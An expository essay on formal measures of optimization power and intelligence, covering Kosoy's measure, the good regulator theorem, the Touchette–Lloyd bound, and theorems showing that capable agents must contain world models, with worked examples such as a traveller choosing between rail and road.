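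A bad choice of machine can also make AIXI behave stupidly. Leike and Hutter construct a *dogmatic prior*, under which AIXI initially thinks it very likely that departing from a certain policy leads to zero reward forever. While AIXI follows the policy, it sees the same things whether or not this punishment exists, so it never gets evidence against the belief. It departs from the policy only if it expects to earn almost nothing by following it. For example, if the policy predicts every third digit of a binary sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong, AIXI will be right a third of the time, while tossing a coin would be right half the time.

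Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are contrived and hope their results will help researchers find a natural one, but the attempts they describe have failed. The physicist Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they imitate one another and proved that no stable weighting exists. Another proposal allows only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, with short programs. But someone still has to choose the standard machine, and the rule may not exclude a dogmatic one. A dogmatic machine that makes AIXI obey whenever AIXI expects at least 1% of the maximum reward needs only about 7 extra bits to imitate the standard machine. The standard machine can imitate the dogmatic one using a fixed overhead plus a description of the dogma, which is short for a policy like "do nothing".

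Adding deliberate exploration to AIXI helps it escape bad starting assumptions. One such agent approaches the best possible average performance on any machine, but it must take actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. Exploration improves the agent, but the measure still depends on the machine, much as Yudkowsky's measure depends on the baseline. We can usefully compare two agents if we choose the machine before seeing either of them, but their scores will still depend partly on that machine.

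### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, combines the two approaches by measuring how improbable a policy's performance is. The definition comes from *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which she wrote with Alex Appel:

g(G) = −log P(L(π) ≤ L(G\*)), where π is drawn at random from ξ

G is the agent's program and G\* is the policy it carries out. L(π) is the expected loss, or how bad the results would be on average, if policy π were in the agent's place. Calculating this expectation requires a *prior*, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses about the world. ξ is the baseline distribution over policies, and Kosoy and Appel suggest one that favors simple policies. With base-two logarithms, *g* measures in bits how improbable it is that a policy drawn from ξ would be at least as good as the agent's.

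For the traveller who has two steps to reach the airport, suppose the baseline gives the best policy a probability of 1/32 because it is more complicated, gives "always rail" and "always road" 1/4 each, and divides the rest among worse policies.

| Policy | Success rate | Chance of drawing one as good | Kosoy's score | Average outcome score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail, then road if still at Home | 86% | 1/32 | 5.0 bits | 0.79 bits |
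| Always rail | 81% | 9/32 | 1.8 bits | 0.75 bits |
| Always road | 75% | 17/32 | 0.9 bits | 0.69 bits |

The last column uses Yudkowsky's measure with the coin-tossing baseline. Arriving is worth 0.92 bits no matter how the traveller gets there, so the three policies score almost the same. Kosoy's score separates them clearly because few policies do as well as the best one, even though the best one succeeds only slightly more often. Her measure also doesn't reward a bad policy for succeeding once by luck.

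It can also deal with the village idiot who knows the password to a fortune. If the prior treats all passwords as equally likely, a policy of entering this one is no better in expectation than entering any other, so the idiot gets no credit. But if the prior contains the right password, the idiot's policy gets a high score again.

The formula requires us to know the agent's goal. *PreDCA*, an account of Kosoy's plan for building a safe AI, explains how to proceed if we don't. For each goal the agent might have, we calculate *g* and subtract the complexity of the goal. Without the subtraction, a table would count as a brilliant optimizer if we took its goal to be existing exactly as it is. That goal takes as many bits to describe as the table does, so subtracting its complexity leaves nothing.

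Another definition, from Kosoy, makes both the goal and the prior part of the description. A policy has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least *g* if there is a goal and a prior for which every policy that does as well is at least *g* bits more complex than the goal and the prior together. She argues that changing the reference machine shifts this number by no more than a constant. A few bits could reverse the order of two weak agents, but they wouldn't matter for an agent with a score in the thousands. This is an advantage over universal intelligence, where the same few bits can make the best agent the worst.

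But a reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's overview of her research, pointed out a serious problem with the definition. A program can contain a description of a goal and search by brute force, for an astronomically long time, for a policy that achieves it. Such a program is very capable, but its score would be low because it's barely longer than the description of its goal. Even an enormous time limit can be described briefly. Kosoy agreed, and treats the version that leaves out computing resources as a toy model.

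Her more realistic version adds up the length of the program, the time and memory it takes to run, and the time and memory it takes to prepare. It uses the logarithm of time, so searching through all strings of *n* bits adds about as much to the total as writing down an *n*-bit answer in advance. A brute-force searcher therefore no longer counts as a simple policy, so an agent that achieves the same results can score high. But someone has to choose the relative weights of the five quantities.

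### Whether computing cost belongs in the measure

People had argued about resource use in 2012, after Stuart Armstrong asked in *How to measure optimisation power* whether anyone had a fully defined measure. One critic objected that Yudkowsky's definition doesn't limit resources, so exhaustive search, which tries every option, gets the highest possible score. Someone replied that the score already accounts for resource use indirectly. If someone will destroy an AI in a year unless it produces something, and it is still working through its options by then, it has achieved nothing and scores zero.

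The critic mostly accepted this but pointed out that exhaustive search scores differently with ten minutes than with ten years. The score therefore describes a particular combination of program, hardware and available time, not an algorithm in the abstract.

Another reader compared two tasks. The first is to find a number that gives a required total when added to a known number. The second, called the satisfiability problem, is to find values of "true" and "false" that make a long logical formula true. If each task has one solution among 2²⁰ candidates, solving either is worth 20 bits. But the first takes only a subtraction, while nobody knows a method that solves every case of the second quickly.

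Part of the answer is that the score measures power, meaning how small the target was, rather than the effort needed to find it. The range of tasks also matters. Any puzzle whose solutions we can check quickly can be translated into a satisfiability problem, so a program that quickly solved all satisfiability problems could also draw up timetables, design circuits and do subtraction. It would far outscore the calculator on a broad set of tasks, even though they tie on this pair.

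Legg and Hutter deliberately leave the amount of computation an agent uses out of their definition of intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block had described a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a table, and argued that it has no real intelligence. They respond that they don't care whether an agent is clever or "absurdly inefficient", as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. Leike and Hutter prove that a table listing AIXI's actions for enough initial steps would score almost as well as AIXI on Legg and Hutter's measure.

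Yudkowsky would call such a table powerful but not intelligent, because he measures intelligence as power divided by resources. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this division makes little sense. He proposed describing how each input affects a system's output on each task, and then asking which input deserves to be called intelligence. Yudkowsky objected that creative minds often reach a goal by a new route that nobody had listed among the inputs and outputs.

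A calculation supports Hanson's criticism of the division. Someone who draws one option at random from a very large set scores 1.4 bits on average. Someone who draws 1,000 and keeps the best scores 10.8 bits on average, but only 0.011 bits per draw. By this measure, random search is most efficient when it stops after one guess, which is absurd as a standard of intelligence.

Ordinary usage doesn't fit the ratio either. One reader imagined a supercomputer that thinks like a third-grader and a phone that thinks like a second-grader with a thousandth of the resources. We would still call the supercomputer more intelligent. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence* added that something is a resource only if we could use it for another goal. So the efficiency of a step towards a goal matters, but it makes no sense to ask whether an agent used too many resources to get everything it ultimately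 wants.

It seems better to compare systems with the same resource budget, or to report how performance rises with the budget, than to divide performance by budget.

### Learning new skills from little experience

François Chollet, the creator of the machine learning library Keras, focuses on a different resource, the knowledge and experience a system learns from. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. If two chess players start with the same knowledge and reach the same level, one after 100 games and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent. Chollet argues that skill at a task isn't evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. His definition resembles dividing by the optimization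 that went into making the system.

Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to keep prior knowledge and practice roughly equal. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and the rules differ from puzzle to puzzle.

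In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on an unpublished set of these puzzles, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. This was a great advance on earlier language models, but it also showed that a score alone doesn't measure efficiency. The test's organizers now report the cost per puzzle alongside the score. They have also made harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps the grid format, while ARC-AGI-3 uses small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the goal and scores higher by taking fewer actions.

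### Trading training for search

A system can use computing power for training beforehand or for search when it makes a decision. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021) measured how far one can replace the other. Jones trained programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The programs used the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which combines a neural network that suggests moves with a search through possible continuations. With each tenfold increase in training, a program could play equally well with about 15 times less search, until it used almost none.

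Which program is more efficient therefore depends on how often we use it. Suppose one program takes a million units of computing to train and 150 units of search per game. By Jones's ratio, a program trained with ten million units needs only 10 per game. The program with more training uses less computing in total only after about 64,000 games.

Snell, Lee and colleagues found a similar trade in language models in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2025), but it depended on the task's difficulty. On math problems that a small model could already solve some of the time, giving it more computing power to work on its answers could beat a model about 14 times larger with the same total computing power. On the hardest problems, extra attempts and revisions helped very little, and using the computing power for training worked better.

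## How much information steering requires

Someone who has one attempt at a four-digit combination lock and no information about the code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it, whichever code they try and however much computing power they have. If the code is on a note beside the lock, anyone who can read the note can open the lock on the first attempt.

Not every task is like this. Control theorists distinguish *open-loop* control, which ignores the current state of the thing being controlled, from *closed-loop* control, which responds to it. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* calls these *blind* and *sighted*, and compares two ways of keeping out noise. Earplugs are blind because they work without detecting the sound. Noise-cancelling headphones pick up the incoming sound and play an inverted copy of it, which removes more noise and can let voices through. A blind policy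 can therefore do part of a job, and the question is how much information a system needs to do better.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known result on this question is the *good regulator theorem*, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). A regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The state includes the bird's flight and the wind, and the response is how the hunter aims.

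Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcome is as predictable as possible. They measure predictability by *entropy*, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome. Entropy is 0 if the outcome is always the same, 1 bit if there are two equally likely outcomes and 3 bits if there are eight.

Suppose a room is equally likely to be cold or warm. Heating a cold room brings it to 20°C, leaving a warm room alone keeps it at 20°C, and any mistake leaves the room too cold or too hot. A regulator that heats exactly when the room is cold always gets 20°C, so the entropy of the outcome is 0. If it fails to heat a cold room one time in five, the entropy rises to 0.47 bits.

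The theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always respond in the same way to the same state. If a regulator's responses to one state sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another, it could make outcomes more predictable overall by always aiming for whichever of the two is already more common. The best regulators therefore never vary the outcome for a given state. They might still vary the response, for example by switching between two identical heaters, but this adds needless complexity, so the simplest of them don't.

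Conant and Ashby call such a rule a model of the system, and conclude that a brain must model its environment to the extent that it regulates successfully and efficiently. But a rule that gives the same response to every state also fits their definition. Suppose our regulator can also open all the windows in January, which brings the room to 0°C whatever its state was. If it always does this, the entropy is 0, so it counts as a good regulator that contains a model of the room.

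A reader of John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) gave a similar example about trash. A city that tries to clean its streets succeeds on some days and fails on others, while a city that does nothing has reliably filthy streets. Another reader replied that "good" in the theorem only means keeping outcomes regular, and that Conant and Ashby never claimed otherwise. That is a fair reading of their paper, but it makes the theorem much less relevant to pursuing goals.

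Wentworth's own main objection is that the proof gives the regulator direct access to the state, so the regulator has nothing to work out. A device that merely copied the state as its response would count as a "model". If the regulator instead receives indirect data from which it could deduce the state, the simplest best regulator behaves as if it first deduced the state and then responded, but the proof doesn't show that it takes these steps internally.

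Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, likewise argues that the definition covers systems that don't use an internal model, and that the theorem is therefore no evidence that agents need one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that artificial-life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model.

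### Storing information before the task arrives

Wentworth's repair adds a memory and a delay. The regulator first receives data about the system and stores some of it. Only later does it learn which task it faces, and it must then act using just the task and its memory. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gives four conditions:

1. The regulator always chooses actions with the highest expected utility.
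2. Information arrives in at least two stages, so the regulator has to store some of it until it acts.
3. The regulator stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
4. The possible tasks are varied. Whenever two sets of data imply different probabilities for the system's states, at least one task has different best actions for the two.

Under these conditions, the memory must be equivalent to the *posterior distribution*, which gives the probability of each state in light of the data.

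For example, suppose someone hears one of four weather reports in the morning. Two imply a 20% chance of rain in different words, one implies 40% and one implies 70%. In the afternoon, they must decide whether to carry an umbrella, which is worthwhile if the chance of rain is above 50%. If that is the only possible task, they just need to remember "umbrella" or "no umbrella". But suppose they might instead have to decide whether to dry laundry outdoors, which is worthwhile if the chance is below 30%. They must then remember whether the chance was 20%, 40% or 70%, but nothing else about the report, such as which wording of the 20% forecast they heard.

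The general proof follows the same reasoning. If two sets of data imply the same probabilities, the same actions are best, and storing the difference would waste memory. If they imply different probabilities, some task requires different actions, so the memory must distinguish the two sets.

This improves on the 1970 theorem because it concerns what is inside the regulator. But it determines only which information the memory contains, not how the memory is organized. For example, the person could write "A", "B" or "C" on a card. One reader applied the result to neural networks, treating the training data as the early information, the network's weights as the memory and a new image to classify as the task. But real networks don't make perfect decisions, they don't have to store the minimum, and their training tasks may not be varied enough. At best, the theorem is a reason to expect networks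 to keep whatever information has mattered for their tasks so far.

Wentworth works with expected utility and was unsure whether a regulator with imperfect information would behave similarly if it minimized entropy instead. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version of the theorem for that case.

### The Touchette–Lloyd bound

These theorems apply only to the best possible regulators. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit that holds for good and bad ones alike:

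entropy removed ≤ the most that any blind policy can remove + information observed

The entropy removed is the state's entropy before the action minus its entropy afterwards. The information observed is the *mutual information* between the original state and the action, the number of bits by which learning the action reduces our uncertainty about that state. This information is zero for a blind policy.

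Their simplest example is a system with two states and a controller that can only leave the state alone or flip it. Picture a coin under a cup, equally likely to show heads or tails. To make sure it ends up heads, a player has to turn it over exactly when it shows tails. A player who can't see the coin gets heads half the time whatever he does. The entropy is 1 bit before and after, so he removes none. A player who looks under the cup observes 1 bit and can always get heads, which removes 1 bit of entropy. A glimpse that is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits of information. A player who relies on it gets heads 90% of the time, which removes 0.53 bits of entropy.

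If the rules also allow the player to swap the coin for one with two heads, he can remove the whole bit without looking. The bound accounts for this by including what blind policies can achieve. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), gives the example of a hand brake, which acts the same way whatever the car is doing.

*Proof Explained* explains the bound by sorting the original states into groups according to the action the sighted policy takes. Within each group the action is the same, so the policy is effectively blind there and can't remove more entropy than the best blind policy. Any further reduction comes from the sorting, because the average uncertainty within the groups is lower than the overall uncertainty by exactly the mutual information. In the coin example there are two groups, heads and tails, and no uncertainty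 within either.

The bound is often loose. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes a game in which a computer picks a random five-digit binary code, which starts with 5 bits of entropy, and a player enters a guess. If the guess is right, the computer changes the code to 00000. Otherwise, it leaves the code alone.

| Digits the player can see | Entropy afterwards, in bits | Entropy removed, in bits |
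|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |

The blind term in the bound is 1 bit here, not 0.06, because it covers every possible starting situation. If the code were either 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, a blind player could enter 11111 and always end up with 00000, which removes 1 bit. So if a player removes 2.17 bits, we can infer only that he observed at least 1.17 bits, although he actually saw four digits. Testing him in other situations can raise this minimum. If every code ends in 1, the same player always guesses right and removes all 4 bits of entropy, so he must have observed at least 3 bits.

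### What one observed bit can unlock

In this game, seeing the first digit removes only 0.09 more bits of entropy than seeing none, while seeing the last digit after the other four removes another 2.83 bits. In 2023, Wentworth conjectured that one bit of observation allows at most one additional bit of optimization.

He measured optimization by a system's ability to achieve whatever goal it receives. Suppose we give the system a random goal and show an observer only the outcome. The system's score is the number of bits the observer can learn about the goal. For example, a system that can reliably produce any of eight outcomes on request scores 3 bits. The coin example fits Wentworth's conjecture, because a player who can't see the coin can't deliver heads or tails on request and scores 0 bits, while one who can see it scores 1.

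A locked panel provides a counterexample to the conjecture. Suppose the panel has 1,000 switches and its code is a single binary digit. The player enters a digit and a pattern for the switches. If the digit is right, the switches take on that pattern, and if it is wrong, they all turn off. A player who knows the digit can produce any pattern, which is worth 1,000 bits. A player who doesn't know it fails half the time and scores about 500 bits. Observing one bit therefore adds about 500 bits, and this gain has no upper limit because it grows with the number of switches. With a million switches, it would be about 500,000 bits.

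Longer codes increase the contrast. If a 50-digit binary code protects a million switches, a player who has to guess the code scores about a billionth of a bit, and one who knows it scores a million bits. The ratio between the two scores still has a rough limit. With a one-digit code, a blind player can assume the digit is 0 and be right half the time, so seeing the digit can't do much more than double a large score.

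All of this is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd, who measure how certain the result becomes rather than how much choice the player has over it. Suppose the 1,000 switches start in random positions. A blind player can turn them all off by entering the all-off pattern with either digit, which removes all 1,000 bits of uncertainty. Seeing the code lets the player choose a different pattern, but he can't remove more than those 1,000 bits. The five-digit game also stays within the bound, which limits the total rather than the gain from each digit. A player who sees all five digits removes 5 bits, and the limit is 5 + 1 = 6.

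*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (2023) argues that a key gives this much leverage only if the world is already set up like a lock. One reader gave the example of a thief who steals a rich player's password in an online game. The password may be only 40 bits long, but it is useless to a thief who knows nothing about the game. If we also count knowledge of the rules, written out in full, the thief needs more bits of knowledge than he gets of optimization. But this accounting doesn't give a firm limit, because a short rule such as "If the code is right, copy the pattern to the switches" can cover any number of switches. The accounting does help with the case of a village idiot who learns the password to a fortune. His few bits of knowledge determine who controls the money, but other people had to accumulate it and build the bank.

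### Knowledge, goals and longer tasks

Having information doesn't guarantee that a system can steer. A player who sees all five digits of the code and enters the opposite of each has 5 bits of mutual information with the code, but he never guesses right and so does worse than the best blind player. The bound accounts for knowledge of the state but not knowledge of how the world responds to actions. *Proof Explained* lists a similar theorem for that second kind of knowledge as an open problem.

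The bound can also fail to detect information that a goal requires. *Goal directed optimisation requires information* (2026) gives the example of someone who has to go out suitably equipped for the weather. Suppose the chance of rain is 50%. Staying at home always fails, but because the result is predictable, it is the best blind policy for removing entropy. The Touchette–Lloyd bound therefore doesn't imply that someone who goes out with the right equipment 99% of the time has any information about the rain, although that person must have at least 0.92 bits. The paper fixes this with a new version of the bound, which uses KL divergence to measure how far the results are from a chosen goal distribution. This version does imply that the successful person has information about the weather, but a correction term makes it less tidy than the original.

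Both bounds cover a single step, but most goals that require intelligence take many. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider a reward that adds up over time in a controlled Markov process with *n* states and *m* actions. They prove that the optimal policy carries exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment.

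The airport example has three places and two ways to travel, so there are 2³ = 8 policies that choose one way to travel from each place. Suppose we know nothing about the transition probabilities. For every environment where rail is the best choice at Home, there is an equally likely one where the railway and the road have swapped probabilities and the road is best. The same is true at the other two places, so each policy is optimal in one eighth of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore gives us 3 bits of information. This holds for any reward that depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state.

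Three bits is very little compared with the table of transition probabilities, which has 12 independent numbers. The optimal policy shows which way to travel is better from each place, but not by how much. The 3 bits measure what an observer could infer from the policy, whether or not the traveller knows anything, so someone following three instructions copied from a friend carries just as much information. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) uses a similar idea for individual programs, measuring a regulator's information about the world by how much knowing the regulator shortens a description of the world.

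Harwood and colleagues' result applies only to policies that are exactly optimal, deterministic and memoryless. It doesn't cover the traveller who has two steps to reach the airport, because the best action at Home depends on how many steps are left. We don't yet know how much information a nearly optimal policy must carry. The result also concerns a policy for a single goal. An agent that does well at many goals reveals more about its environment, possibly enough for an observer to reconstruct the whole table.

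## When success shows that an agent has a world model

Shakey, a mobile robot from the late 1960s, looked at a room, built a model of it, used the model to plan a path, and then followed it. Rodney Brooks (1991) complained in *Intelligence Without Reason* that robots like this were painfully slow because they spent most of their computing time on perception and building the model. His own robot Allen avoided obstacles without a map. It kept reading its sonar and steered away from anything close, including people walking past.

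Brooks summed up his approach in the slogan "The world is its own best model." He thought complete internal models of the environment were impossible to obtain and that an agent could act competently without them. He also expected the approach to eventually explain human intelligence, though he called this an empirical question.

An agent can use sensors instead of a stored record of where things are now, but it can't sense what an action will lead to before taking it. Richens and colleagues, who cite Brooks as the classic opponent of world models, prove that an agent can't do well at enough different goals without knowing what its actions will lead to. An observer who knows only how such an agent responds to its goals can work out, within a known margin of error, how likely each action is to have each result.

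### What the agent must be able to do

A world model here means a set of estimated transition probabilities, like the table for the journey to the airport, with a limit on how wrong each estimate can be. Other researchers use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists learned simulators and video generators among the things people call world models, and adds that we can view even a policy as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues calculate how accurate the model inside a policy has to be.

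The environment must meet the same conditions as the airport example. The agent always sees which state it is in and never chooses at random. Its simplest goals are to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are chains of these in a fixed order, or a choice between several such chains. *Goal depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest chain. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through ten actions, each with a required result, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The repair is the longer chain, so the goal has depth 10 if each action and its result count as one sub-goal.

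Reaching the airport within two steps is a goal of depth 2. It is met if the next state is the airport, or if the next state is anything and the one after that is the airport. The best policy succeeds 86% of the time, and always going by rail succeeds 81%. *Regret* is the gap between a policy's success rate and the best success rate, as a fraction of the best, so always going by rail has a regret of 1 − 0.81/0.86, or about 0.06.

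Now suppose an agent's regret is at most δ on every goal up to depth *n*, where *n* is greater than 1. For any transition with true probability *p*, the agent's policy then determines an estimate whose error is at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives this limit for a transition that happens half the time.

| Goal depth | Regret 0 | Regret 0.1 | Regret 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
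| 5 | 0.35 | 0.37 | no limit |
| 21 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

At depth 5, we learn little even from a very good agent. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.5 and the agent's regret is 0.1, the estimate of that probability could be anything from 0.13 to 0.87. At depth 101, it has to be between about 0.43 and 0.57. Greater depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate, but does so at depth 1,001, must have information roughly as accurate as that of the agent with a regret of 0.1 at depth 101.

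The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent was trained, how it works inside or whether its preferences are consistent. It also avoids the main weakness of the good regulator theorem, under which a rule that always does the same thing counts as a model.

### Betting on a transition

The proof works by making the agent bet. Suppose we want to know how often the train from the station reaches the airport. We ask the agent to take that train ten times and give it two ways to win. It can start by going by rail and then reach the airport on at most *k* of the ten tries, or start by going by road and then reach the airport on more than *k* of them. The first action only shows us which bet the agent has made.

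Between tries, the traveller has to get back to the station. A sensible policy is certain to get back, because there is no deadline and every place can be reached from every other. The chance of winning therefore depends only on the bet and on how reliable the train is. The train's true success rate is 0.9. The probability of reaching the airport more than 8 times in 10 tries is 0.74, so a perfect agent bets on "more than 8" over "at most 8". The probability of reaching it more than 9 times is only 0.35, so the agent then prefers "at most 9". It switches sides at 9 out of 10, which gives the estimate 0.9.

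Each try involves two sub-goals, taking the train from the station and then ending up in the required place. Ten tries plus the first action make a goal of depth 21. At this depth, the theorem allows an error of up to 0.1 for an agent with a regret of 0.1. The error here is zero, because such an agent can make the worse bet only if that bet is at least 90% as likely to win as the better one, and the two bets' chances are never that close.

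An agent with a regret of 0.1 must switch roughly between the 47th and 53rd percentiles of the number of successes. A regret of 0.9 widens this range to between the 9th and 91st. As the number of tries increases, these percentiles get closer together as a share of the tries. With an even chance of success and a regret of 0.9, the agent switches within 5 of the expected 25 successes in 50 tries, and within 15 of the expected 250 in 500. The errors are at most 0.10 and 0.03, well below the theorem's limits of 0.22 and 0.07 in the table. Those limits are loose because the proof uses an inequality that holds for any distribution.

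The method works badly for rare events. Suppose a train has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on any trip. The chance of no breakdown in 50 trips is 95%, so even a perfect agent bets on no breakdowns and we estimate the risk as zero. The theorem guarantees an error below 0.005 for an agent with a regret of 0.1 at this depth, but this bound is almost five times the true probability. An agent can therefore do well at many demanding goals without knowing about rare accidents.

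### Recovering the model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. For each amount of experience, they trained ten agents, each on a separate run of exploration, and averaged the results.

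At depth 50, the recovered probabilities had an average error of 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those with 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst regret was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still worked, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the depth at which the agents' average regret was 0.04.

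Increasing the depth beyond about 100 hardly reduced the error. For the most experienced agents, the error was 0.032 at depth 100 and 0.031 at depth 600. These agents had tried each action in each state about 100 times on average, and a probability estimated from 100 tries is typically off by a few percentage points. So the remaining error probably came from the agents' own mistaken beliefs about the environment. This fits another result in the paper, that the same method recovers an agent's model, whether or not the model is right, if we assume only that the agent does well by that model's standards.

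The experiment is weak evidence for the main claim because the researchers built all the agents around an explicit model. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. It shows that observers can recover such an agent's model from its choices alone, but it doesn't show that an agent trained without an explicit model would have one too.

### Goals about the next step

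At depth 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no limit. Richens and colleagues show that no proof could give a limit on any single transition probability from goals about the next step alone, even if the agent is perfect at all such goals.

Suppose a traveller at Home always goes by rail, whichever next state is the goal. This policy is perfect if rail and road have the same effects, because then every choice is equally good. But the chance of reaching the airport, which would be the same by either route, could be anything from 0 to 1. The same argument works for any choices we might observe, so they never rule out any value of that chance.

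To succeed at the next step, an agent needs to know only which action is best. Even a perfect thermostat needs to "know" only that heating is more likely than not heating to bring a cold room closer to 20°C, not how likely either is to do so. Longer goals require more knowledge because the agent has to bet for or against the same event, so it must judge whether the event is more likely to happen than not.

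Much of what Allen did was close to this next-step case. When something is near, the robot needs to know which way to turn, and it can look again a moment later. So Brooks was right about a large class of behavior, but his claim is much harder to defend for goals whose steps depend on one another.

### A policy for one goal

Most systems pursue only one goal or a few, so we can't ask them to make thousands of bets. For this case, Harwood and colleagues showed that the optimal policy for a single reward carries *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about an environment with *n* states and *m* actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is 20 × 2.32, or about 46 bits.

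An environment of that size has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent transition probabilities, because each action in each state has 20 possible results and the last probability follows from the other 19. Recording each probability to six binary digits would take 11,400 bits. The optimal policy for a single reward therefore carries less than half a percent of the information in even this rough description.

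The 46-bit result also holds for an agent that cares only about the reward at the next step, as long as it might start in any state. This seems to contradict the theorem that success at the next step gives no limit on any probability.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose there are two actions, each of which either works or fails, and we consider every pair of success rates equally likely. We can picture these pairs as the points of a square, with the first action's success rate along the bottom and the second's up the side. Learning that the first action is better rules out the half of the square above the diagonal, and halving the possibilities is worth 1 bit. But the remaining triangle still spans the square's full width and height, so each success rate on its own could still be almost anything from 0 to 1. Our best guess for the first action's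 rate rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but we still can't set a limit on how wrong that guess is.

The number of bits also depends on what we believed beforehand. Harwood and colleagues assume that all environments are equally likely, or at least that relabeling the actions makes no difference. Richens and colleagues don't need this assumption, but their agent has to be competent at a much larger set of goals.

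### Environments that change

An agent might have to cope with changes in its environment instead of changes in its goals. Researchers already knew that a *causal model*, which describes which things influence which others, is enough to find good policies after such a change. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it keeps its regret low across a large set of these changes. If the agent is optimal after every change, the model is exact.

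Richens and colleagues combine this result with their own and conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. Suppose a traveller has a table showing how likely it is that tomorrow's trains will be late, that the station will be crowded, and that both will happen. The two usually happen together, but the table could be the same whether late trains cause crowds or crowds make trains late. The traveller can use it to pursue any goal as long as the railway stays as it is. But if the railway hires staff to disperse the crowds, the trains will become more punctual only if crowds were causing the delays. To adapt without trial and error, the traveller has to know whether they were.

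### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the full state, neither of which is true of most real agents. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

An agent that bets by tossing a coin wins half the time. Even the best agent wins at most every time, so the coin-tosser's regret is at most 1/2, but we can't learn from its choices whether it has a world model. Cifuentes therefore requires a regret below 1/2, which forces the agent to favor the better bet whenever the two bets' chances of winning differ enough. The guaranteed accuracy is lower than for an agent that doesn't randomize. For a probability of 1/2, 50 tries and a regret of 0.1, the limit on the error is 0.12 instead of 0.07.

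Cifuentes proves that the same limit holds for hidden states, even if every state looks the same to the agent. The agent can wander at random and will eventually complete the required number of tries without knowing that it has done so. Only its opening bet matters, and it still needs to know the probability to bet correctly. The result holds because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that always sees the same thing could perform perfectly while knowing nothing about the hidden states.

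Cifuentes also requires the agent to be competent at fewer goals. The original bets allow a huge number of alternative sequences of successes and failures. His version allows only two, a run of successes or a run of failures. Suppose a perfect agent prefers betting on 21 failures in a row to betting on one success, but prefers betting on one success to betting on 22 failures in a row. The chance of success must then be between about 0.099 and 0.103. This requires goals of depth 45 at most. As the depth *n* grows, the error shrinks roughly like (log *n*)/*n*, faster than in the original theorem.

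In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) relaxes the assumption that regret is low on every goal, requiring only that it be low on average over the bets, and lets the agent choose at random. This is far easier to check in practice, but it gives a weaker guarantee. In the original theorem, deeper goals can make the error as small as we like if the regret stays the same. In Nayebi's, the upper bound on the average error never falls below the average regret, however deep the goals are. This makes sense because an agent with an average regret of 0.1 may be hopeless on a tenth of the bets, and we can't learn the truth about those from its choices.

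Nayebi's treatment of hidden states avoids the oddity in Cifuentes's result because the bets concern what the agent will observe. Suppose a traveller hears an announcement and later stands on an empty platform that looks the same whatever was announced. If the announcement was "on time", a train comes within ten minutes 75% of the time. If it was "delayed", a train comes within ten minutes only 25% of the time. A traveller who remembers the announcement can win 75% of bets about the train. If the two announcements are equally common, a traveller who has forgotten it wins only half, which is a regret of 1/3. Low regret on such bets therefore requires a memory that distinguishes the two announcements.

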